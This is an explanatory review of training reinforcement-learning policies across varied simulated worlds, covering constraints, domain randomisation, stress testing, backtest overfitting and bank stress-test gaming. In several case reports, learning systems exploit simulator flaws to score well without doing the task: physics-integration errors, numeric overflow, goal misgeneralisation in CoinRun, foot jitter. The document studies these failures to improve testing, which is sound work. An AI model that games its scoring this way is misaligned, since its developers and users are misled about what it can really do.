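# Training policies across many simulated worlds: constraints, scenario packs, domain randomisation and regime shifts

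## Simulators, constraints and four ways to vary a simulated world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Errors cost money and sometimes injure people, so engineers usually train the program in a simulator, a computational approximation of the real system, before moving it to the real one. Robots have learned to walk over rough ground this way, and drones have learned to beat human champions in races. But every simulator differs from reality somewhere, and a program can come to depend on the difference. Some engineers respond by varying the simulated world throughout training, while others train in one world and test the result rigorously before release. Researchers in robotics, optimisation, econometrics and finance ask whether variation during training protects better than rigorous testing afterwards, especially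 when the program must respect a safety or risk limit.

### Learning inside a simulator

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) includes heating control as an example, which is simple enough to show the parts. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the indoor temperature, the weather and the hour. An *action* is what the controller does next, such as opening a valve halfway. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action; here it describes how the house warms and cools. After every step, the controller receives a *reward*, a single number such as the negative of the energy used. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the controller's observations to actions. An *episode* is a run from a starting state to an end, such as one winter day.

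Training means running a great many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected return J(π), where π stands for the policy:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E denotes an average over all random outcomes, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The average also depends on the transition function, so the same policy has a different J if the house loses heat faster.

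### Why engineers use simulators, and where simulators go wrong

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and no hardware breaks when a policy fails. It can also repeat an experiment exactly, which real robots cannot do, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world because some things, such as human interaction with AI, are hard to simulate, but most training still happens in simulators.

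Simulators contain many errors, most of them mundane. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. Few simulators include the battery, so a simulated motor always has its full torque, while a real one weakens as the voltage drops. Simulated friction is often too low, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues), and the resulting motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. In most simulators an action takes effect instantly, but *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) notes that mechanical parts respond late.

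The scoring can be wrong too. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated success test that passes a part for reaching the right depth in its socket, even though the joint would not hold in a real fixture. A simulator that was once accurate may also become outdated. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), particle accelerators drift with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling, while the simulator stays the same.

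More accurate physics does not always help. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, mentions work on autonomous driving in which a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. It also warns that two systems that behave almost identically on their own can behave quite differently once a controller acts on them. A model has to be accurate in particular respects, and engineers usually cannot know in advance which ones.

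The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real system. Da and colleagues express it as the policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality on the same measure. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two worlds themselves. A policy can do equally well in two worlds that differ, so engineers can shrink the sim-to-real gap without perfecting the simulator. They vary the simulated world during training to make the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors.

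A gap of zero proves little by itself. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the similar gap between training and test scores, which is zero for a model that performs at chance level on both.

### Why a limit stays apart from the reward

A *constraint* is a limit on a cost, such as collisions, losses or hours of cold, that the designer keeps separate from the reward. The standard model for it is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there.) In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the model adds one or more cost functions to the states, actions, transitions and reward, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the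 problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected total cost, calculated just as J is but from costs instead of rewards, and d is the budget. For the house, J could measure energy saved, C the hours below 19 degrees in a day, and d half an hour.

Because C is an average, a policy can stay within budget overall and still have rare episodes that far exceed it. C is averaged over the transitions of one particular world, so a policy within budget in the simulated house may be over budget in the real one.

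A designer could instead drop the limit and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each breach. OpenAI illustrated the problem with this approach when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for training under constraints. In its example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

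Sometimes no choice of fine does the same job as a constraint, as *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows with a small example. Suppose we want to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = 30 degrees, where cos x is about 0.87. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c·sin x instead. For every c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, it jumps to 0 degrees, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, higher than the limit requires. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives 30 degrees. The penalty fails because the problem is not convex, and training a neural network is rarely a convex problem either.

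Even where a good penalty exists, it can take many attempts to find. In a case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while raising d visibly changes the requirement. This seems to me their most practical argument. They do not extend these arguments to soft preferences, for which a penalty may work better. They also concede that a constraint that holds on the training data need not hold on new data, which for a policy trained in a simulator come from a different world.

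### Four kinds of variation

A *scenario* is one fully specified version of the simulated world: its parameters, its shocks and the random seed that determines every chance event. The *nominal scenario* is the designer's single best estimate. "CMDP" can stand for a constrained Markov decision process, but Kirk and colleagues, like many others who write about families of scenarios, use it for a *contextual* Markov decision process, in which some parameters stay the same within an episode but differ between episodes, and which need not contain a constraint.

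A *scenario pack* is a finite, curated set of scenarios. For the heating controller, it could hold a dozen days, including an ordinary January day, a hard frost, a bright spell and a day when somebody leaves the windows open. Researchers use a similar set in Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI. A seed determines each level, and researchers usually train a policy on a fixed set of 200 levels and then evaluate it on the full distribution.

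*Domain randomisation* is the continuous form of the same idea. The designer gives each parameter a distribution, and the training program draws fresh values from it, most often at the start of every episode. Heat loss, boiler efficiency and sensor noise might all differ from one simulated day to the next. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, with ξ for the list of parameters and p(ξ) for the distribution, the goal becomes

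J(π) = E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of J(π, ξ)

A pack of twelve equally weighted scenarios fits the same formula, with p assigning a probability of one twelfth to each. The designer can set how often the frost appears, and a reviewer can read the list. Randomisation covers the values between those scenarios, but somebody has to choose p, and *Reticulating Splines* raises the awkward question of what the right distribution for a coefficient of friction would be.

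An *execution perturbation* is a change between the action chosen and the action carried out. The controller opens the valve, and the valve sticks for ten minutes, or opens to 40 per cent instead of 50. A trader meets the same problem when an order goes through at a worse price than the one on the screen. In 1995, Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during learning. Muratore and colleagues credit them with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, and count such noise as a type of domain randomisation. Execution perturbations are still worth treating separately, because the valve can malfunction at every step while the house stays the same.

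A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move in step. In *correlation compression*, correlations move towards one, so things go wrong together. Suppose a plant heats a hundred flats. On ordinary evenings the tenants turn up their radiators at different times, so the peaks partly cancel and the plant's capacity can be much smaller than their sum. In a cold snap everyone turns them up at once and the benefit of pooling disappears, as it does for an investor whose shares, bonds and property all fall in the same week. A simulator that draws each flat's demand independently will almost never produce such an evening, however wide the range for each flat. *Reticulating Splines* explains a related problem in control engineering, where a system with many inputs and outputs can look stable under independent disturbances but be unstable once the errors depend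 on one another.

A *structural break* is a lasting change in the world's parameters at some date. For example, the owner insulates the loft in March, and the house loses heat at half the old rate from then on. The months before and after are two *regimes*, periods in which the process that generates the data keeps the same parameters. A cold day is not a break, because the house has not changed. Ordinary domain randomisation draws the parameters at the start of an episode and keeps them fixed until the end, so although the policy sees many different houses, it never sees one change. To train the policy on breaks, the designer has to change the parameters during the episode.

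### Two orders of work

The designer can introduce this variation after training or during it. If it comes after, the policy trains only in the nominal scenario and then undergoes a *stress test*, an evaluation under adverse scenarios with no further training. If the policy performs badly under frosts, stuck valves or cold snaps, the designer can reject it or restrict its use. If the variation comes during training, the policy trains across many scenarios, and the designer then tests it on *held-out scenarios*, which the designer has not used to train the policy or to choose between policies. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the basic version of this rule, testing the agent on tasks that were absent from its training and allowing no period of adaptation.

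The condition about choosing is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a designer trains ten policies in the nominal scenario, runs them all through the same set of frosts and ships the best. Although none of the policies trained on a frost, the designer used the frosts to choose the winner, so its score on them is probably inflated. Similarly, if a policy fails a stress test and the designer retrains with the failing scenario included, the designer is now training across scenarios and needs a new frost for the final test.

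Held-out scenarios also vary in how much they differ from the training ones. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between test worlds drawn from the same distribution as the training worlds and those drawn from a different one. For example, new winter days in the same town are a much easier test than a house in another climate.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Case reports describe a particular policy that came to rely on a particular flaw in its simulator. They show that this can happen, and often exactly how, but they can't establish how common it is because nobody writes up the cases where it doesn't happen.

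Theory provides guarantees for domain randomisation when its assumptions hold. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists several results, including a bound on the sim-to-real gap when the program draws uniformly from the candidate simulators, and a result on the amount of data needed that covers only linear systems. Such bounds can be loose. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound for uniform draws grows like N³ log N in the number N of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates raises it more than eightfold. The gap itself may grow far more slowly or not at all.

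Controlled simulations give the best evidence on causes because researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the run with many seeds. Their weakness is that the "real" world is usually a second simulator, which may share the first one's mistakes. Trials on real machines avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two groups that used domain randomisation to move policies from simulation to real accelerators with little or no further training. But hardware trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be few, and without a comparison policy trained in the nominal scenario, researchers cannot tell whether the randomisation was responsible for a success.

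Historical market data includes real crises, with correlations and breaks that a designer might not think to invent. But there is only one history, with a handful of crises, and replaying old prices cannot show how the market would have responded to the policy's own trades.

Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model takes actions such as running code or calling other software, are the newest source. Their environments are software, so researchers can vary them easily and the training world can closely resemble the real one. These agents start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and results about them apply to a motor controller or a trading rule only by analogy.

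## Cases in which a policy learned its simulator instead of the task

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

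Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. An overfitted rule fails even on new data from the same distribution. In their example of telling stars from moons, at least three rules pass the ordinary test: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The training pictures give no reason to prefer shape over the other two. Randomising sizes in the test would expose the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule, so a test has to change the feature that the shortcut uses.

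Testing a policy in the simulator that produced its training data may not reveal that it learned the simulator instead of the task, even over a thousand new episodes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the sim-to-real gap in robotics can be seen as shortcut learning, in which the policy adapts to specific details of the simulation. In each case below, some feature stayed constant during training and the policy came to depend on it. Researchers seldom tested which variation would have stopped the shortcut from working, so most of the answers here are inferred from how the shortcut worked.

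### Errors in the simulated physics

Many of the older cases come from digital evolution, in which a program generates many candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones and copies them with random changes. Like reinforcement learning, this method favours whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved.

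In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on swimming. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves time forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow movements but accumulate for fast ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained free energy from the errors and swam at impossible speeds. The integration method was the same in every trial. Sims repaired the simulator, but he could instead have varied the step length between trials and included some very fine steps, so that twitching worked in some trials and failed in others.

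In later work on soft robots by Cheney and co-workers, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution therefore produced robots of only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out sent the robot drifting across the floor. Drawing the step length independently of body size would have broken the link between small bodies and long steps.

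Varying the scenarios doesn't expose a simulator error that affects all of them in the same way. In a 1997 case, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once it produced near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Changing the aircraft didn't expose the error because the simulator used the same faulty arithmetic for all of them. Feldt would have had to vary the arithmetic, for instance by running some landings with a number format that could hold larger values.

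Systems trained on real hardware can also overfit to their training conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks in that chip. Evolving the circuit on several chips at several temperatures would probably have prevented this.

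Policies still learn to exploit their simulators. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a matching simulation in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. In the team's early experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly, which pushed the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The policies depended on the softness and damping of the simulated contact between foot and floor, which were the same in every episode. The team adjusted these settings until rapid jitter no longer moved the simulated robot. They mention domain randomisation as another remedy but did not use it. It would have helped only if the randomised range included contact settings under which jittering gained nothing.

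A robotic fish shows why randomising over a wide range may not be enough. In the fluid model in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), forces don't depend on earlier motion, so the model cannot distinguish a large, slow stroke from a small, fast flutter. An unconstrained policy learned the flutter. Randomising the model's coefficients would probably not have helped, because no choice of coefficients makes the forces depend on earlier motion. Randomising the motor looks more promising, because the real motor could not reproduce such a rapid oscillation, and a sluggish simulated motor would have made the flutter less rewarding. The researchers never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish, so its failure there is a prediction.

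Some newer simulators are themselves neural networks, trained on recordings of a robot. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one whose public recording holds 200 seconds of a single trotting gait on flat ground, without a fall. Singh trained new simulators from scratch, trained policies inside them and ran those policies in a separate physics model, where they all fell or stood still. A network trained without examples of falls has little basis for predicting one, so a policy trained inside it may learn movements that would topple the robot. An obvious next test would be to add falls and near-falls to the recording. The amount of data may also matter, since the published simulator, apparently trained on millions of steps, did produce policies that walked. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on new physics data. All 18 became more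 accurate at short range, but 13 produced failing policies.

### A coin that never moved

A policy can also learn a shortcut even when the simulator has no errors, if the designer has left a pattern in the task. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored the current object, eating after poison and abstaining after food. The shortcut stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

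The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. The policy starts at the left of each level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The policies still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* is the paper's term for failures in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

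A program generated the training levels, with different terrain and enemies each time. This variety taught the policy to handle obstacles, but the coin was still at the end of every level. A 2023 replication, *CoinRun*, used 100,000 training levels and had the same problem. Its policy picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, but mostly because the coin happened to be on its way. The policy did not seek the coin out and kept moving past it.

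Langosco and colleagues then trained more policies with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. If a policy that ignores the coin still collects it in about 59 per cent of the randomised levels, as in the replication, then it misses the coin in only 41 per cent of that 2 per cent, or fewer than one in a hundred training levels. Training can apparently move a policy away from a shortcut that rarely fails, at least when the better rule is easy to learn.

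The kind of variation matters too. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first fixed the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The policy kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun a modest spread was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins throughout it. So 2 per cent is not a general rule, and how many different levels a policy needs is a separate question.

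Some models that control robot arms have replayed memorised movements, as some policies for Atari games did. Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, tests them on their training tasks with only tiny changes in where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects further, and models that had scored above 90 per cent on the standard test failed almost completely. Two of them, OpenVLA and pi0, dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the stronger pi0.5 tolerated displacements of up to about 0.4. When the experimenters removed an object, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper there.

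The obvious fix is to move the objects during training. *RageVLA* (2026) combines varied training data with a perception system that gives the policy each object's position, and its performance declines far more slowly than pi0.5's as the objects move. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the varied data, because the perception system changed as well. *RageVLA* argues that the policy needs both, since varied data helps only if the policy can perceive what has varied.

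### One price history and many strategies

In finance, the simulator is often a *backtest*, which runs a trading strategy on historical prices to see what it would have earned. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns, so steady gains score higher than erratic ones with the same average.

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms, which users had written and tested on the online platform Quantopian, with each algorithm's performance on at least six months of later market data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance (R² below 0.025), so choosing algorithms by that ratio would have worked little better than choosing at random. Measures of risk, such as volatility,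 were more informative.

One explanation is *backtest overfitting*. Bailey, Ger and colleagues point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can try thousands, millions or even billions of variants of a strategy on the same prices and keep the best. Some variants will do well by luck, and the search selects those. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that relatively few attempts are enough to produce high simulated performance.

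A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Take a worthless strategy, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over T years of data, its measured annual ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√T. If an analyst tries N independent strategies of this kind and keeps the best, the expected score is

expected best ratio ≈ m(N) / √T

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten strategies m is about 1.54, and for a hundred about 2.51. With one year of data, the best of ten worthless strategies therefore has an expected ratio of about 1.5, which would look excellent to most investors. Four years of data halve that figure, but trying a hundred strategies brings it back up to about 1.25. An investor who doesn't know N cannot interpret the score, and *Pseudo-Mathematics* notes that analysts rarely report it.

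Every variant is tested on the same price history, and the winning strategy depends on accidents of that history. Testing each variant on several histories, such as other markets, other decades or simulated price paths, would reduce the advantage it gets from luck in any one of them, although simulated paths introduce their own errors.

Besides overfitting, performance can decline because markets change or other traders copy a profitable idea. Alpha Architect (2018), a site that summarises investment research, describes a study in which 215 strategies promoted by investment banks deteriorated by a median of 73 per cent between backtest and live trading. That figure alone doesn't separate the causes. Wiecki and colleagues have better evidence for overfitting, because they found a larger gap between backtest and later performance for algorithms that their writers had backtested more often.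 A general change in the market would not by itself produce that pattern.

Choosing a robot's policy by its simulator score carries the same risk. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation without domain randomisation, then tested ten of them, from across the range of scores, on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that scored best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Ten policies on one robot are a small sample, but an earlier study had found a similar problem in simulated control tasks. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found that ranking algorithms by their training scores led to the wrong choice when the test conditions differed.

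### What the cases cannot establish

These cases don't show how often policies learn their simulator instead of the task. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They propose surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are.

Research papers probably contain too few exploits, because authors tend to report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. The Open Ant's jittering feet, for example, come from early experiments that the team otherwise left unreported, and the details are in the supplement. Collections of anecdotes contain too many exploits, and there is no good way to average the two kinds of source. The 888 trading algorithms are a partial exception because the sample includes both successes and failures, but they all come from one platform.

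It can also be hard to tell whether the policy or the simulator caused a failure. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found simulated tests in which a robot placed an object correctly and the physics engine then threw it out of its container. In one episode, a can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second without the robot touching it, because the engine had detected a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures included an error of this kind, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. When a policy fails in a second simulator, the cause may therefore be a shortcut it learned in the first or a bug in the second.

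The claim that variation would have prevented a shortcut is best supported where researchers tested it. They varied the order of food and poison and the positions of the coin and the cheese, and each time the shortcut weakened or disappeared. All three shortcuts depended on a feature that the designer could see and move. For the twitching swimmers and the overflowing brake, the designer would have had to suspect the integration method or the number format before thinking to vary it.

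## What a stress test after training can and cannot correct

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels, the trained policies looked for coins. Moving it only in a final test exposed the shortcut but did not change the policy. The main argument for varying the world during training is that it changes which policies training produces, whereas a stress test only selects among policies already trained. How much this matters depends on whether ordinary training ever produces a good policy to select.

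### Two policies and a crisis

Suppose training can produce one of two trading policies. Policy S earns 10 in a calm year and loses 20 in a crisis year, while policy R earns 7 in a calm year and 2 in a crisis year. A designer who trains only on calm years will always get S, because it earns more in those years. A stress test then shows the loss of 20, and the designer rejects S. But the designer still doesn't have R, and more training on calm years will only produce S again.

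Now let crisis years make up a share p of the training years. The average scores are

S: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

R: 7(1 − p) + 2p = 7 − 5p

Training yields R only if 10 − 30p is less than 7 − 5p, which requires p to exceed 12 per cent.

| Crisis weight in training | Average score of S | Average score of R | Policy that training yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7 | S |
| 5% | 8.5 | 6.75 | S |
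| 12% | 6.4 | 6.4 | either |
| 20% | 4 | 6 | R |

Including a crisis in the pack therefore doesn't guarantee that training yields R. In a pack of twelve equally weighted years, one crisis has a weight of 8.3 per cent and training still yields S. With two crises, the weight is 16.7 per cent and training yields R. A simulator that draws crises at their natural rate will also produce S if they come one year in twenty.

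At that rate S earns more on average, 8.5 against 6.75. R is the better choice only if a loss of 20 does harm that the average leaves out, such as bankrupting the fund. The designer can allow for this by giving crises more weight in training than they have in reality, or by setting a limit on the crisis loss, which would rule out S however much weight crises are given.

A stress test cannot supply a better policy, but a designer who has seen S fail can build one by hand, for example by adding a rule that sells everything when a crisis begins. Engineers often make repairs like this. If the rule takes effect after a quarter of the damage, the repaired policy loses 5 in a crisis instead of 20, and on average it beats R as long as crises fill less than 30 per cent of years. It works only if the rule recognises a crisis early enough. Because it is a new policy, it needs its own test, including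 in calm years, when a false alarm would cost money.

### Models that tie on ordinary data

S beats R in calm years, so no number of calm training runs will produce R. Repeated training is more likely to produce the good rule when it scores the same as the bad rule in the training world. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) separate these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Such models may still behave very differently on other data. In a *structural* failure, the flawed rule does better in training. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so a model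 that ignored them would have scored worse.

The paper's simplest case of underspecification is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. If the rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.7 with D = 2 fits the data as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. But about 5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and about 48 per cent under the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

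They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained each network many times, changing only small details such as the random seed, checked that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, and stress-tested them all. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones.

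Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

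A designer can exploit this spread by training many copies and using a good stress test to pick one that does well. Without the test, the choice would be random, since ordinary scores give no reason to prefer the copy that scored 66 to the copy that scored 0.

However, selection has limits. The fifty image classifiers averaged only 19.7 per cent on pixelated images. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of fifty should reach about 25 per cent, which is still very poor and recovers perhaps 5 of the 56 points lost to pixelation. A good result on one stress test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 copies of BERT through a dozen such tests and found that scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness.

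Some differences between copies are just noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes an experiment with 1,000 copies of a smaller BERT model.

 

In the 2023 paper, the 15 per cent of copies with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 per cent on the test set, so selecting them achieved almost nothing. The differences between copies of a larger BERT model were mostly real. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the spread between their ResNet-50 copies. The spread was larger than chance would produce on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, but about what chance would produce on ordinary images.

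Training may also rarely produce the good rule, even when that rule scores as well as a bad one. In CoinRun, fetching the coin scored as well as running to the end of the level, yet policies generally didn't learn to fetch the coin. If one training run in fifty yields a good policy, the designer needs an average of fifty runs to get one, plus a test that can identify it.

When the rules do tie, changing the training may not reduce performance on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health, and how much it did so varied with the seed. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the timestamps did just as well on ordinary data. R, by contrast, gives up 3 in every calm year. All of these models are classifiers or predictors,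 so their results apply to policies only by analogy.

### What a pass is worth, and how retesting erodes it

Suppose a stress test passes every good policy and, by luck, 5 per cent of bad ones. If half the policies that training produces are good, about 95 per cent of those that pass will be good. If one in ten is good, the figure falls to 69 per cent, and if one in a hundred is good, to 17 per cent. If training produces only S, every policy that passes is bad. So the same test gives more assurance after varied training, provided the variation has raised the share of good policies.

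A bad policy is more likely to pass the test by luck if the designer keeps retraining and retesting. Suppose every attempt produces a bad policy, and each has a 0.95 probability of failing the test. The probability that twenty independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the probability that at least one passes is about 0.64. Anyone who sees only the passing result will think that the designer found a safe policy.

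Real attempts are not independent, because policies from similar training runs tend to fail together. This makes a lucky pass less likely than this calculation implies. But designers also see which scenario caused a failure, adjust the reward or the network, and try again. Each adjustment carries some information about the test into the training, even if no training episode contains a test scenario. After enough rounds, the policy fits those scenarios in particular, much as a strategy chosen as the best of many backtests fits one price history.

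A designer can also deliberately feed failures back into training. Eniser, Lin and colleagues did this in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, with six simple simulated tasks, including two driving ones. Before training, they generated pairs of starting situations in which one was an easier version of the other. If a policy consistently earned less reward from the easier start, it was performing below its ability there, and they counted that start as a bug. They ran this check after every 2 per cent of training and began some later episodes from the bugs they had found.

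The number of bugs fell clearly in two tasks and slightly in two more, with mixed results in the other two. Eniser and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit when there are few bugs to train on. They also appear to have counted bugs in the same pool of situations that supplied the extra training starts, so part of the improvement may be specific to that pool. Counting bugs in a new pool would show how much of the improvement carries over.

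### The Federal Reserve's argument over a known test

Bank regulators face a version of this problem. Each year the US Federal Reserve specifies a hypothetical recession, uses its own models to estimate what large banks would lose in it, and checks whether they would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. A bank's choice of assets corresponds roughly to a policy, and the bank can change that choice in response to the test.

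*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that 10 of the 19 institutions in the first stress test, in 2009, needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and that nine of them raised what they needed privately within six months. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time of the test. The test identified the shortfall, but the banks closed it because regulators ordered them to raise capital and the government stood ready to provide it.

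Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has based part of each bank's capital requirement on its stress test result, so a bank that reduces its projected losses can operate with less capital. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some banks were already deliberately using a shortcut to reduce them. They bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the hedges at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

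In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that parts of its stress test were too opaque. On 24 October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite comment each year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The banks' groups welcomed public review of the models. They have a point, because a secret model can be wrong for years without outsiders being able to find the error.

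Barr (2025), who voted against the proposals, compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Barr predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks find the same assets, they will all be exposed to the same loss. Barr also expects banks to object only to the parts of a model that raise their requirements, so that public comment gradually weakens the test. Barr says the proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but does not estimate by how much.

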